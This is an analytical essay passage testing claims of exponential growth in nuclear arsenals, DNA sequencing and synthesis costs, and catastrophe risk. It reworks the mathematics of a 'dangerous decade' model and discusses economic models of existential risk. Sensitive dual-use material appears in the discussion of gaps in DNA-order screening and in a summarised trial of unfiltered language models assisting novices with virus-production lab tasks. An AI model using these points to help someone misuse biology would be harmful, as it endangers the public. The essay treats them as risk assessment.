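The number of warheads kept rising for 25 years after the largest bomb. It peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen 83 per cent, to 12,187, by the start of 2026, according to estimates in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated page of the Federation of American Scientists. The combined yield of the American arsenal peaked much earlier, at about 20,000 megatons in 1960, and fell to around 2,000 by 2021 because the warheads had become both smaller and fewer.

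Arms control explains part of the decline. The START I treaty of 1991 committed the United States and the Soviet Union to cuts, and its successor New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (long-range weapons ready for use). But most of the decline took place in the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War removed the main reason for owning so many. Kristensen and colleagues therefore object when officials credit recent agreements for it. The United States and Russia still hold 86 per cent of all warheads. The other seven nuclear states have always wanted relatively few, and none sees a need for more than a few hundred.

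The number of nuclear states grew quickly at first, then slowed. The United States was alone in 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The number had grown from one to five in nineteen years, doubling about every eight years. Had that pace continued, it would have passed the number of countries in the United Nations by about 2007 and would now be around 950. Only four more states have armed themselves and kept their weapons: Israel (which has never confirmed it), India, Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea, the most recent, first tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built a handful of bombs and then dismantled them.

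Restraint has mattered much more to the spread of nuclear weapons than it did to their yield. Bomb fuel is hard to make, but many industrial countries could make it and have chosen not to. Almost all of them belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. Several also rely on an American promise to defend them, which reduces their need for a bomb of their own.

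Nuclear weapons are based in more countries than the nine that own them. The United States keeps about a hundred nuclear bombs at bases in five or six European countries, counting Turkey. Russia appears to have nearly finished a warhead storage site in Belarus, according to Kristensen and Korda's *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that 42 countries are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence, while a growing majority reject them.

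### A smaller bomb is still a bomb

Someone who accepts the danger premise can reply that the size of the largest bomb is the wrong measure. The American arsenal of 2021 still held about 100,000 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, and ordinary warheads are large enough to cause a nuclear winter. The number of warheads can also be misleading. Kristensen and colleagues reject comparisons between today's total and the 1950s total because the forces that carry the weapons are now vastly more capable. A single modern missile with several warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten enemy silos.

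This is a good reply, but it implies that even a 2,500-fold growth in yield is poor evidence of growing danger. Anyone who says that "capability" has kept growing exponentially would have to name a unit for it and give figures. Otherwise they can always switch to whichever measure happens to be rising.

How long the halt lasts depends on what caused it. A physical limit would be permanent, but a government can leave a treaty or decide that it needs larger bombs after all. Sakharov's team designed and built the Tsar Bomba in four months, using a casing left over from a cancelled project, so a state that decided to repeat the work would not need long. Some analysts already suspect that Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo, may carry a very large warhead. Vehicle speed records have also stalled, and the same question applies to them.

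### The arsenals in 2025 and 2026

The long decline in warheads is nearly over. The world total fell by 144 during 2025, but the number available for military use rose by 141, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). That number has grown for nine years in a row, to about 9,745. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. They have about 2,400 of these left and are dismantling fewer each year. In *World nuclear forces* (2026), published in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda expect that countries may soon add new warheads faster than old ones are dismantled.

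China is expanding its nuclear forces on a large scale. SIPRI's estimate of its arsenal rose from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, and China now has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. India added a few warheads. Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260, and France plans new bomber squadrons that will require more weapons. North Korea, with about 60 warheads, says it wants to expand its arsenal "exponentially". Russia's usable stockpile of roughly 4,400 warheads is slightly larger than a year earlier, but SIPRI attributes part of the change to better information. The large increase in Russian short-range weapons that the Pentagon predicted around 2020 has not happened.

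High costs and technical failures are slowing the replacement of older weapons. America's next land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original budget. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches.

No treaty has limited the two largest arsenals since New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits in place, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China is reluctant to join because its arsenal is so much smaller, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains. The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought.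 They promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

So far the new growth is slow. An increase of 130 to 141 usable warheads a year is about 1.4 per cent, a rate that would double the stockpile in roughly fifty years. China's stockpile grew by an estimated 3 per cent or slightly more in 2025. The US Department of Defense has said that China will have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. China had 620 at the start of 2026, so its stockpile would have to grow by nearly 13 per cent a year to reach that number.

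## Reading and writing DNA: falling cost and wider access

Nuclear weapons have spread to only a few states. Biotechnology is the usual example of a technology that spreads more widely, because companies sell its tools openly and at falling prices.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, whose order carries the instructions for building an organism. Sequencing means reading that order. An organism's complete DNA is its genome, and one copy of the human genome has about three billion bases. No routine method reads a whole genome from end to end, so laboratories break it into fragments, read each one and reassemble them by computer. Synthesis means writing DNA by making a strand with its bases in a chosen order. Manufacturers make short strands, called oligos, and join them into genes.

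### The first cost curves

In 2000 Rob Carlson, then a research fellow in Berkeley, began collecting figures on how fast and how cheaply people could read and write DNA, telephoning laboratories for rough estimates and searching journals for the rest. Carlson (2022) recalls that a reviewer of his first paper on the subject, published in 2003, knew of no data suggesting that sequencing was improving exponentially. The physicist Freeman Dyson was sceptical too. Kurzweil then began to cite the figures, and an article in The Economist popularised the name "Carlson curves". Carlson took years to get used to the name, because the curves are "just data rather than a law of the universe".

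His early prices show sequencing getting cheaper at roughly the rate that computing power grew. Reading one base cost $1 in 1995, 25 cents in 2000 and 5 cents in 2003, so the price halved every 30 months at first and then about every 15. Over the full eight years, it halved every 22 months on average. Under Moore's law, as biologists usually quote it, computing power doubles every 24 months.

### Sequencing after 2001

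Carlson no longer tracks sequencing and refers readers to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the US National Institutes of Health. From 2001, it recorded costs at the sequencing centres it funded. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the whole series, which divides into three periods. The last column of the table shows how far the cost would have fallen if it had halved every two years.

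| Period | Cost of a human genome | Halving time | Actual fall | Fall at the pace of Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 20 months | 13-fold | 8-fold |
| Oct 2007 – Oct 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5 months | 923-fold | 4-fold |
| Oct 2011 – May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 34 months | 14-fold | 39-fold |
| Whole series | $95.3 million to $562 | 14 months | 170,000-fold | 1,300-fold |

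The sudden fall came from a new generation of machines. The centres began reporting costs from them in January 2008, and the cost of a genome dropped by more than half in a single quarter. Most of this fall was over by late 2011. The cost fell by only 29 per cent in the three years to April 2015, dropped by two-thirds in the next quarter when another new machine came into use, and then hardly moved for almost four years. The figures are noisy, so the halving time for the last stretch could be anywhere from 30 to 38 months depending on which of the final quarters one picks, but anything in that range is slower than computing.

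Extrapolating from past trends would have overestimated the cost of sequencing a genome at first, and later underestimated it. In October 2007, extending the trend since 2001 would have predicted a cost of about $1.3 million four years later, 168 times the actual cost. In October 2011, extending the trend of the previous four years would have predicted a cost of about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022.

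The series stops in May 2022, and Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) had no later data as of November 2026. The only figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the sellers themselves. Illumina (2025), a leading maker of sequencing machines, puts the price of sequencing a genome at around $200, down from $1,000 in 2015. Complete Genomics (2026) advertises $100 and Ultima Genomics (2026) $60, the lowest claim so far.

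Whether the decline has sped up again depends on the starting point. From Illumina's $1,000 in 2015 to Ultima's $60 in October 2026, the price halved about every 33 months, still slower than computing. Starting instead from NHGRI's $562 in May 2022, the figure halved every 16 months, which is faster than computing. But this second calculation compares a cost with a price. NHGRI counted labour, equipment and overheads, while companies decide what to include in their prices, and NHGRI warns that a price can be higher or lower than the true cost.

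The price of sequencing a genome also depends on the product. PacBio (2026) lists a genome at $345 because its machines read much longer fragments, which are easier to assemble. Human Longevity (2026) charges consumers $599 for a clinical-quality genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single curve will replace the old one.

### Synthesis became cheaper more slowly

Carlson's is still the best long series on DNA synthesis prices. The price of an oligo fell from 15 cents a base in 2003 to 5 cents in 2017, halving about every nine years. The price of synthetic genes fell faster, though unevenly.

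| Period | Price of a synthetic gene, per base | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 – 2006 | $4 to $1 | 18 months |
| 2006 – 2014 | $1 to 15 cents | 35 months |
| 2014 – 2017 | 15 cents to 2 cents | 12 months |
| 2003 – 2017 | $4 to 2 cents | 22 months |

Over the fourteen years, the cost of writing a gene fell by a factor of 200 per base, slightly faster than Moore's law. The cost of reading a base fell by a factor of roughly 200,000.

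Carlson attributes the difference mainly to demand and competition. In *On DNA and Transistors*, a post on his website from around 2016, he writes that people want more transistors in every new device, so chipmakers can sell more of them each year as the price falls. A company that makes a drug in living cells needs only one correct copy of the DNA, because the cells copy it as they grow. Makers of synthetic DNA therefore struggle to make up for lower prices with higher volume. One market survey put worldwide sales of synthetic genes at just $137 million in 2014. Sellers have often charged less than their costs, and most of the companies that once sold synthetic genes no longer exist. In sequencing, by contrast, many firms with rival technologies competed, which drove the cost down.

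Carlson expects prices to rise at times, when sellers can no longer afford losses or when competition weakens. He has also been surprised by how far prices fell. In the post, he estimated that gene prices were falling by only about 5 per cent a year, but his later data show a drop of 80 per cent between 2014 and 2016.

Recent prices are hard to establish. In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), Carlson writes that manufacturers can now assemble genes from oligos made in tiny volumes on arrays. Quoted prices for these oligos run from a thousandth of a cent to a tenth of a cent per base, a hundredfold range that is too wide to show how fast the price is falling.

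### Is biotechnology faster than Moore's law?

In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (November 2018) wrote that progress in biotechnology was "even quicker than Moore's law" and that the price of sequencing a genome had fallen by a factor of tens of millions in two decades. NHGRI's figures show a 77,000-fold fall from 2001 to November 2018. Even starting from the entire US cost of the Human Genome Project, $2.7 billion, the fall to the 2018 cost of one genome is only about two million-fold. The fall had also paused, with a genome costing $1,245 in October 2015 and $1,232 in November 2018.

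The cost of sequencing a genome fell slightly faster than Moore's law until 2007, far faster from 2007 to 2011, and more slowly than Moore's law from 2011 to 2022. The average decline over the whole period was much faster than Moore's law, but almost all of that lead comes from 2007 to 2011.

The size of the fall also depends on the measure. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost per base fell more than 4,000-fold, while the cost per genome fell 923-fold. The new machines read shorter fragments, so NHGRI assumed that laboratories would have to read each base 30 times on average to get a usable genome, up from six. Neither figure includes the cost of assembling and interpreting the sequence.

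Carlson prefers to measure productivity, in bases per person per day, and by that measure sequencing has recently improved much faster than Moore's law. One Ultima machine can read over 30,000 human genomes a year, and a person needs about an hour to start a run. But productivity leaves out the price of the machine and its chemicals, so it can rise sharply while the cost of a genome barely changes. Nobody has published new productivity figures for a synthesis instrument since 2008.

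### The access argument

People usually cite sequencing figures as evidence that biotechnology is advancing quickly, but concerns about misuse are mostly about synthesis. The argument is that as tools get cheaper, more people can use them, and a small fraction of those people are malicious or careless, so the number able to cause a catastrophe grows.

Shovelain and Turchin estimate how much falling prices widen access. Wealth in the United States roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.59, so halving the price of something multiplies the number of people who can afford it by 2^1.59, or about three. They then assume that everyone with access has some small chance of using the technology dangerously, whatever their motives, and use the growing number of people with access to calculate the risk of catastrophe. They expect amateur biologists to develop as computer hackers did, starting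 with experiments and moving on to revenge and profit, but they think the most likely biological catastrophes would not cause human extinction.

Biology is cheap to enter compared with other advanced industries. Carlson estimated in 2013 that developing and marketing a new sequencing technology cost more than $100 million, when a new chip factory cost about $10 billion. Using such technologies costs far less than developing them, and a small laboratory can now order genes that only a well-funded one could have afforded in 2003.

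But being able to pay for sequencing doesn't mean being able to do it. By Shovelain and Turchin's rule, the fall in the cost of a genome from 2001 to 2022 multiplied the number of people who could afford one by about 200 million. That is not absurd, since hundreds of millions of people could afford $562. But hardly any of them could operate a sequencing machine. They would be buying a service, which would teach them almost nothing about laboratory work.

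### From price to ability

A low price per genome often depends on running an expensive machine at large scale, which favours central facilities over garage labs. Complete Genomics' $100 genome comes from a machine that lists for $800,000 and can process over 28,000 genomes a year. Element, a competitor, planned to sell a desktop machine for $689,000 in the second half of 2026, according to *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform*, a post on an industry blog.

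Synthesis has been even more centralised. In 2014 four or five companies competed for most of the gene synthesis market, and the largest claimed a quarter of it. For a decade after 2011, nobody could buy a new synthesis machine on the open market, so most customers had to order from a company. Companies can therefore screen orders, and many check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous ones.

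Screening weakens the link between price and danger because a refused customer cannot get the DNA at any price. But it protects only to the extent that sellers take part. Checking an order costs about the same however little the DNA costs, so as prices fall, screening takes up a growing share of revenue in a business that already struggles to make money. Laboratories with their own synthesis machines would not have to place orders, and Carlson noted in 2022 that new machines might be coming onto the market again.

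Much laboratory work also relies on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and demonstration and find hard to put into words, such as how to handle samples without contaminating them or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Cheaper DNA doesn't provide this skill, so the access argument depends on skill spreading some other way, and AI is the means usually proposed.

### A trial with 153 novices

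*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can make up for missing skill. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

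For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. Their five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

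The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI having any effect from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Even this difference fell just short of statistical significance when all participants were counted. People with AI also tended to get further into the tasks they failed to finish.

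Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI raises the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.6, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86 per cent. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it uses far more of the data.

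The novices in both groups had a free laboratory and free materials, yet only 6 per cent of them completed the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12 per cent to succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. But more than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Tacit skill therefore limits access, but more for some tasks than for others, and people can learn some of it from videos. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

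The trial made the work look easier in some ways than it would be for someone acting alone, because the organisers provided the equipment, simplified certain tasks and did not require anyone to link the steps into one continuous project. It made the work look harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help or study at home. A determined group could take longer and recruit a trained biologist.

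The results also apply only to models from mid-2025 and to people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues say their figures are not a worst-case estimate. Models often gave wrong answers on the DNA sequence analysis task, and the researchers note that newer, specialised systems make fewer such errors. Better models could therefore raise the figure of 1.4 considerably, although they might help less with manual skills. No comparable trial of models from 2026 appears to have been published.

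A single trial also can't show a growth rate. If the number of capable people were doubling every two years, it would grow by a factor of 1.4 in about one year, so AI assistance on that scale would amount to a one-time gain of about a year. AI would make access grow exponentially only if the benefit kept multiplying from one generation of models to the next, and testing that would take a series of trials with the same tasks.

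## A model in which catastrophe becomes near-certain within a decade

In 2018 Shovelain and Turchin mathematically modeled the risk of global catastrophe as access to dangerous technology grows. They concluded that the cumulative risk would rise from negligible to near certainty within about ten years, and that this "dangerous decade" could begin as early as the 2020s.

Shovelain and Turchin stopped work on their paper in 2018 and left it as an unfinished draft. One of its formulas consists of four question marks, and in several notes they question their own equations. One of them later posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum and wrote that AI and warfare with billions of drones now seem far greater risks than the others, but that the basic idea of explosively growing risk still holds.

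### A fixed number of actors

Suppose n actors each have the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in any given year, independently of one another. The chance that none of them does so in T years is

(1 − p)^(nT).

The probability of a catastrophe is 1 minus the probability that none occurs. With 100 actors and a p of 1 in 100,000, it reaches 10 per cent after about 105 years and 95 per cent after about 3,000. A table in the draft has 95 per cent where the formula gives 9.5, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

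Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once individuals can destroy it. The median is about 0.7/(np) years, where n is the number of people with that power and p is each person's chance per year of using it. He counted only two such people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, but thought biotechnology could soon add many more. Between 2008 and 2015, almost 180,000 people published at least five papers involving genetic techniques. If new methods made 10,000 people capable of ending civilisation, and each had a 1-in-10-million chance per year of doing so, the risk would reach 1 per cent in ten years and 50 per cent in about 700. Publication is a loose proxy for this ability, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms.

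### An exponentially growing number

Shovelain and Turchin object that Sotos keeps the number of actors constant. They let it grow as n(t) = ae^(kt), where a is the initial number and k the growth rate, and give two formulas for the result. The first multiplies the survival probabilities for each year, using that year's number of actors. The second puts the final number into the formula for a constant number, and the draft includes a question about why this would be wrong. It is wrong because it treats everyone with access in the last year as if they had had it from the start. Shovelain and Turchin plotted this second formula, although the first is correct.

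The correct calculation adds up the hazard over time. For small p, the hazard at time t is pae^(kt), so the cumulative hazard H and the probability of catastrophe P are

H(T) = (pa/k)(e^(kT) − 1), P(T) = 1 − e^(−H(T)).

Sotos derives the same integral in an appendix. For P to rise from 5 to 95 per cent, H must grow 58-fold, from 0.051 to 3.0. If the initial risk is small, H doubles each time the number of actors doubles, so the rise takes log₂ 58, or about 5.9, doublings, whatever p is. At one doubling every two years, that is about 12 years. Making p ten times smaller delays the whole curve by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is less than seven years.

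The plotted curve has a second error. Shovelain and Turchin describe a doubling every two years, but they plot e^(0.5t), which doubles every 1.4 years. The table shows the effect of both errors when the model starts with one actor whose p is 1 in 100,000.

| Version | Years to 5% | Years to 50% | Years to 95% | From 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As plotted in the draft | 12.1 | 16.7 | 19.3 | 7.2 years |
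| Correct sum, doubling every 1.4 years | 15.7 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 8.1 years |
| Correct sum, doubling every 2 years | 21.6 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 11.7 years |

The correction lengthens the dangerous decade and delays its start, but does not eliminate it. At this step, the probability of catastrophe grows exponentially while it is small and then levels off at 1, rather than growing at least double-exponentially as the abstract claims. The chance of survival falls double-exponentially, much as it does in human ageing, a comparison the paper also makes.

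### When the decade would come

We cannot tell from the model when the dangerous decade starts. In their table, Shovelain and Turchin put 2020 ten years after the starting point, which amounts to assuming one capable actor in 2010 and about 150 in 2020. They call the years illustrative. With those dates, the cumulative risk would be 37 per cent by 2026 and 99 per cent by 2030, so the absence of such a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against the model.

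The figure of 12 years also depends on knowing p. If p is instead equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million, and so on down to 1 in a billion, averaging the five curves gives a risk that takes about 31 years to go from 5 to 95 per cent. On each curve, most of the rise still happens within about a decade, but nobody could say in advance which curve applies.

The result depends even more on the doubling time. Shovelain and Turchin base their doubling time of two years on Moore's law and the price of DNA sequencing, but the number of people who can afford a technology is a poor guide to the number who can use it. If the number of capable actors grew by 2 per cent a year, it would double every 35 years, and the dangerous period would last about two centuries instead of a decade.

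They also say that the risk would still rise very quickly if some of the exponential terms were linear. That is wrong if the number of actors is one of those terms. If that number grows linearly from near zero, the cumulative hazard grows as the square of time, and reaching 95 per cent takes 7.6 times as long as reaching 5 per cent. A society that reached 5 per cent after 22 years would reach 95 per cent after 168.

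### More dangerous tools and more kinds of danger

In the third step, each actor also becomes more dangerous as the technology improves. Shovelain and Turchin write the risk per actor as a double exponential, p(t) = be^(ce^(dt)), because they argue that a growing number of researchers will progress toward a dangerous technology ever faster. With the numbers they plot, catastrophe goes from unlikely to almost certain within one two-year doubling period.

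This sudden jump comes from the formula they chose. In their example, p is about 0.4 per cent after two years and passes 100 per cent after 2.9 years, which is impossible for a probability. The draft contains a note on whether the formula should prevent this. They give no data for c or d. A simpler assumption is that the risk per actor grows exponentially at a rate m, so the hazard grows at k + m. If the number of actors and the risk per actor both double every two years, the hazard doubles every year and the dangerous period lasts about six years, which is still alarming but far from a sudden jump.

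The fourth step adds new types of risk, with the expectation that their number will also grow exponentially. The paper raises the question of whether to add the probabilities of the different types or multiply the chances of surviving each. Multiplying is correct for independent risks. Two risks of 60 per cent each would add up to 120 per cent, but the chance that at least one happens is 84 per cent. Adding the hazards is also correct, so k would rise further if the number of types really grew exponentially. The historical list of extinction options gives little reason to think it does, since a straight line fits the list about as well as an exponential curve.

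### Are all actors equally dangerous and independent?

The model assumes the same p for every actor, but people who gain access later may differ from the first ones. The result depends only on the sum of the individual risks, which a few reckless people can dominate. Sotos gives the extreme case of someone who acquires the skill specifically to end civilisation, so that p is 1. But later users may work with safer equipment and under stricter rules, which would lower p. If the average p fell by a third each time the number of actors doubled, going from 5 to 95 per cent would take about 14 doublings, or 28 years.

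The risk also depends on how independent the actors are. If 1,000 independent actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If the same trigger would set all of them off, such as a fault in software they share, the chance is only 0.1 per cent. Real actors probably fall somewhere in between, because they share suppliers and safety rules, and a near miss by one may make the others more careful. But Shovelain and Turchin point out that many people might release less harmful viruses at around the same time, and that together these could cause a global catastrophe even if no single release would.

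### A ceiling on the number of actors

The number of actors cannot grow exponentially forever. Sotos calls the version of his model with unlimited growth "nonsensical" over long periods and uses it only for short ones. Because the number of actors has a ceiling, the claim that p hardly matters holds only if p is large enough. If the number of actors doubles every two years, the risk reaches 95 per cent when there are roughly 1/p of them. If p is 1 in 100,000, that takes about 100,000 people, which is conceivable. If p is 1 in a billion, it takes about a billion, and there will probably never be that many people capable of causing a catastrophe.

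If the number of actors follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of N, the cumulative hazard becomes

H(T) = (pN/k) ln[1 + (a/N)(e^(kT) − 1)].

The table repeats the corrected example, again with one initial actor, a p of 1 in 100,000 and an initial doubling time of two years.

| Ceiling on actors | Yearly risk at the ceiling | Years to 5% | Years to 50% | Years to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 | 29 | 33 |
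| 100,000 | 63% | 22 | 29 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 22 | 33 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 25 | 89 | 320 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 65 | 706 | 3,009 |

A ceiling of 100,000 makes almost no difference, while one of 1,000 spreads the danger over three centuries. The curves in the first four rows start out similarly, so we could not tell from early data which row applies.

Shovelain and Turchin's main remedy is a ceiling of this kind, imposed by a global control system that would license a limited number of actors and enforce safety rules everywhere. They suggest that a superintelligent AI, a stronger United Nations or one dominant country might run it, but admit that the AI and the dominant country would carry great risks themselves. A ceiling alone only delays catastrophe, because every row of the table still ends in it as long as p stays above zero and does not fall.

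### Defence

The model leaves out defences. A defence that stopped nine out of ten attempts would have the same effect as dividing p by ten, delaying the danger by less than seven years. To keep the hazard constant, the share of attempts that get through would have to halve each time the number of actors doubled.

Sotos doubts that defenders could keep up with biological attacks. They would have to detect an attack, develop a remedy and distribute it, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease took hold. Different attacks might also need different defences, so if there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, civilisation would be exposed for a million years.

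Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In one of their models, both sides search for unknown flaws in software. Suppose there are ten flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them on average. Attackers can use only the flaws defenders have missed. If both sides spend x units, the attackers have x(1 − x/10) usable flaws on average. That is 0.9 when each side spends one unit, 2.5 at five units, and none at ten. More investment helps the attackers at first, because the two sides find different flaws, and later helps the defenders, who eventually find them all. Their model of a ground invasion has the same pattern, because a large enough army can defend an entire border.

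The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold:

- Full defence of any one point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, defenders can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, attackers can exploit gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds to a meaningful degree if it succeeds at any point, and fails if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Interceptors get in one another's way, so a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them, and doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the expected number of hits.

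Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. If Sotos is right that each attack needs its own defence, defenders are far from covering every attack, and more investment on both sides could favour attackers for a long time. Measures that work against any pathogen, such as isolating communities, would cover many attacks at once. In either case, Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that both sides invest more. Falling prices could multiply the number of attackers without anyone spending more on defence, so the result does not show that defence will catch up by itself.

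### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same relation between cumulative hazard and survival to the very long run. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard stays finite, which requires the yearly hazard to fall towards zero fast enough. In Shovelain and Turchin's model the yearly hazard never falls, so catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress, and faster growth only makes it happen sooner.

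If more advanced technology eventually brings safety, faster growth can lower the total risk, because people spend less time at each dangerous level. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year until technology reaches a safe level. If that takes 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 39 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 25 years and the chance falls to 22 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard then rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Long-term survival in their model requires two conditions. A richer society must be able to lower the hazard by putting its additional output into safety while keeping consumption the same.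 The value of extra consumption must also decline quickly enough as people get richer, which means that the parameter γ in their equations must be greater than 1. They use 1.5, in line with common estimates.

In their illustrative simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. They chose the values partly to make the curve clear, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast.

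A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that if today's risk is low and the coming peak is high, stagnation might be better than growth. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of survival would fall to 65 per cent after about 430 years and keep falling. So stagnation could be safer for many generations but still be fatal in the end.

The argument is weaker if the danger is what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, which comes from introducing new technologies rather than from having them. Without any safety policy, faster development doesn't change the total risk if each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly it arrives. It increases the total risk if developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another. Good policy can make faster growth safer in more of these cases, but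 the result remains ambiguous.

Two recent papers apply this distinction to AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that slower research means more months at each level of capability, and so more risk from existing systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during an unrestrained AI takeoff, which is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. It divides this hazard equally between transition risk and the risk from existing systems. In its model, a pause stops transition risk at once, while the risk from existing systems continues but shrinks as safety research accumulates.

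The most doubtful assumption in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is that society responds well. A single planner weighs consumption against safety, whereas the actors in Shovelain and Turchin's model are thousands of individuals whom no planner may be able to control. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft, argued that rivalry can make states spend on dangerous technology however rich they are, because they fear being conquered. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early model tied risk to consumption, although the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their revised model meets his objection, but they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous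 technology speeds up, the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes less favourable assumptions. When advanced AI does nothing to reduce the risk, faster growth raises the extinction hazard in its model. Even then, one version of the model makes the hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth in consumption adds only a constant amount to the hazard each year. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They argue that raising consumption conflicts with lowering total risk only when growth exceeds that rate.

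### Smaller disasters may come first

Shovelain and Turchin also suggest that a disaster that killed many people but not everyone might stop technological progress before anyone could cause a larger one. They cite an estimate by Willard Wells that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as likely as larger ones. If that ratio stays constant and the first disaster of either kind permanently ends the growth of technology, some catastrophe is still nearly certain, but the chance that it causes extinction is only 25 to 33 per cent.

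This protection depends on how quickly disasters follow one another and on what happens afterwards. If the number of actors grows very fast, several smaller disasters might strike before the first has slowed progress. If civilisation recovers, the danger starts again. With the same ratio, the chance that a smaller disaster comes first three times in a row is between 30 and 42 per cent. Halting progress also does not remove existing technology, so any survivors who kept it would still face its hazard.

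## World population and output: faster than exponential, then slower

Shovelain and Turchin assumed that the number of dangerous actors grows at a constant rate. World population, the longest growth record we have, instead grew faster than exponentially for centuries, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Since the 1960s, its growth rate has fallen by more than half. World output, the total production of goods and services, followed a similar course. Both records bear on the feedback premise, because people invented the technology that fed more people.

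### The doomsday equation

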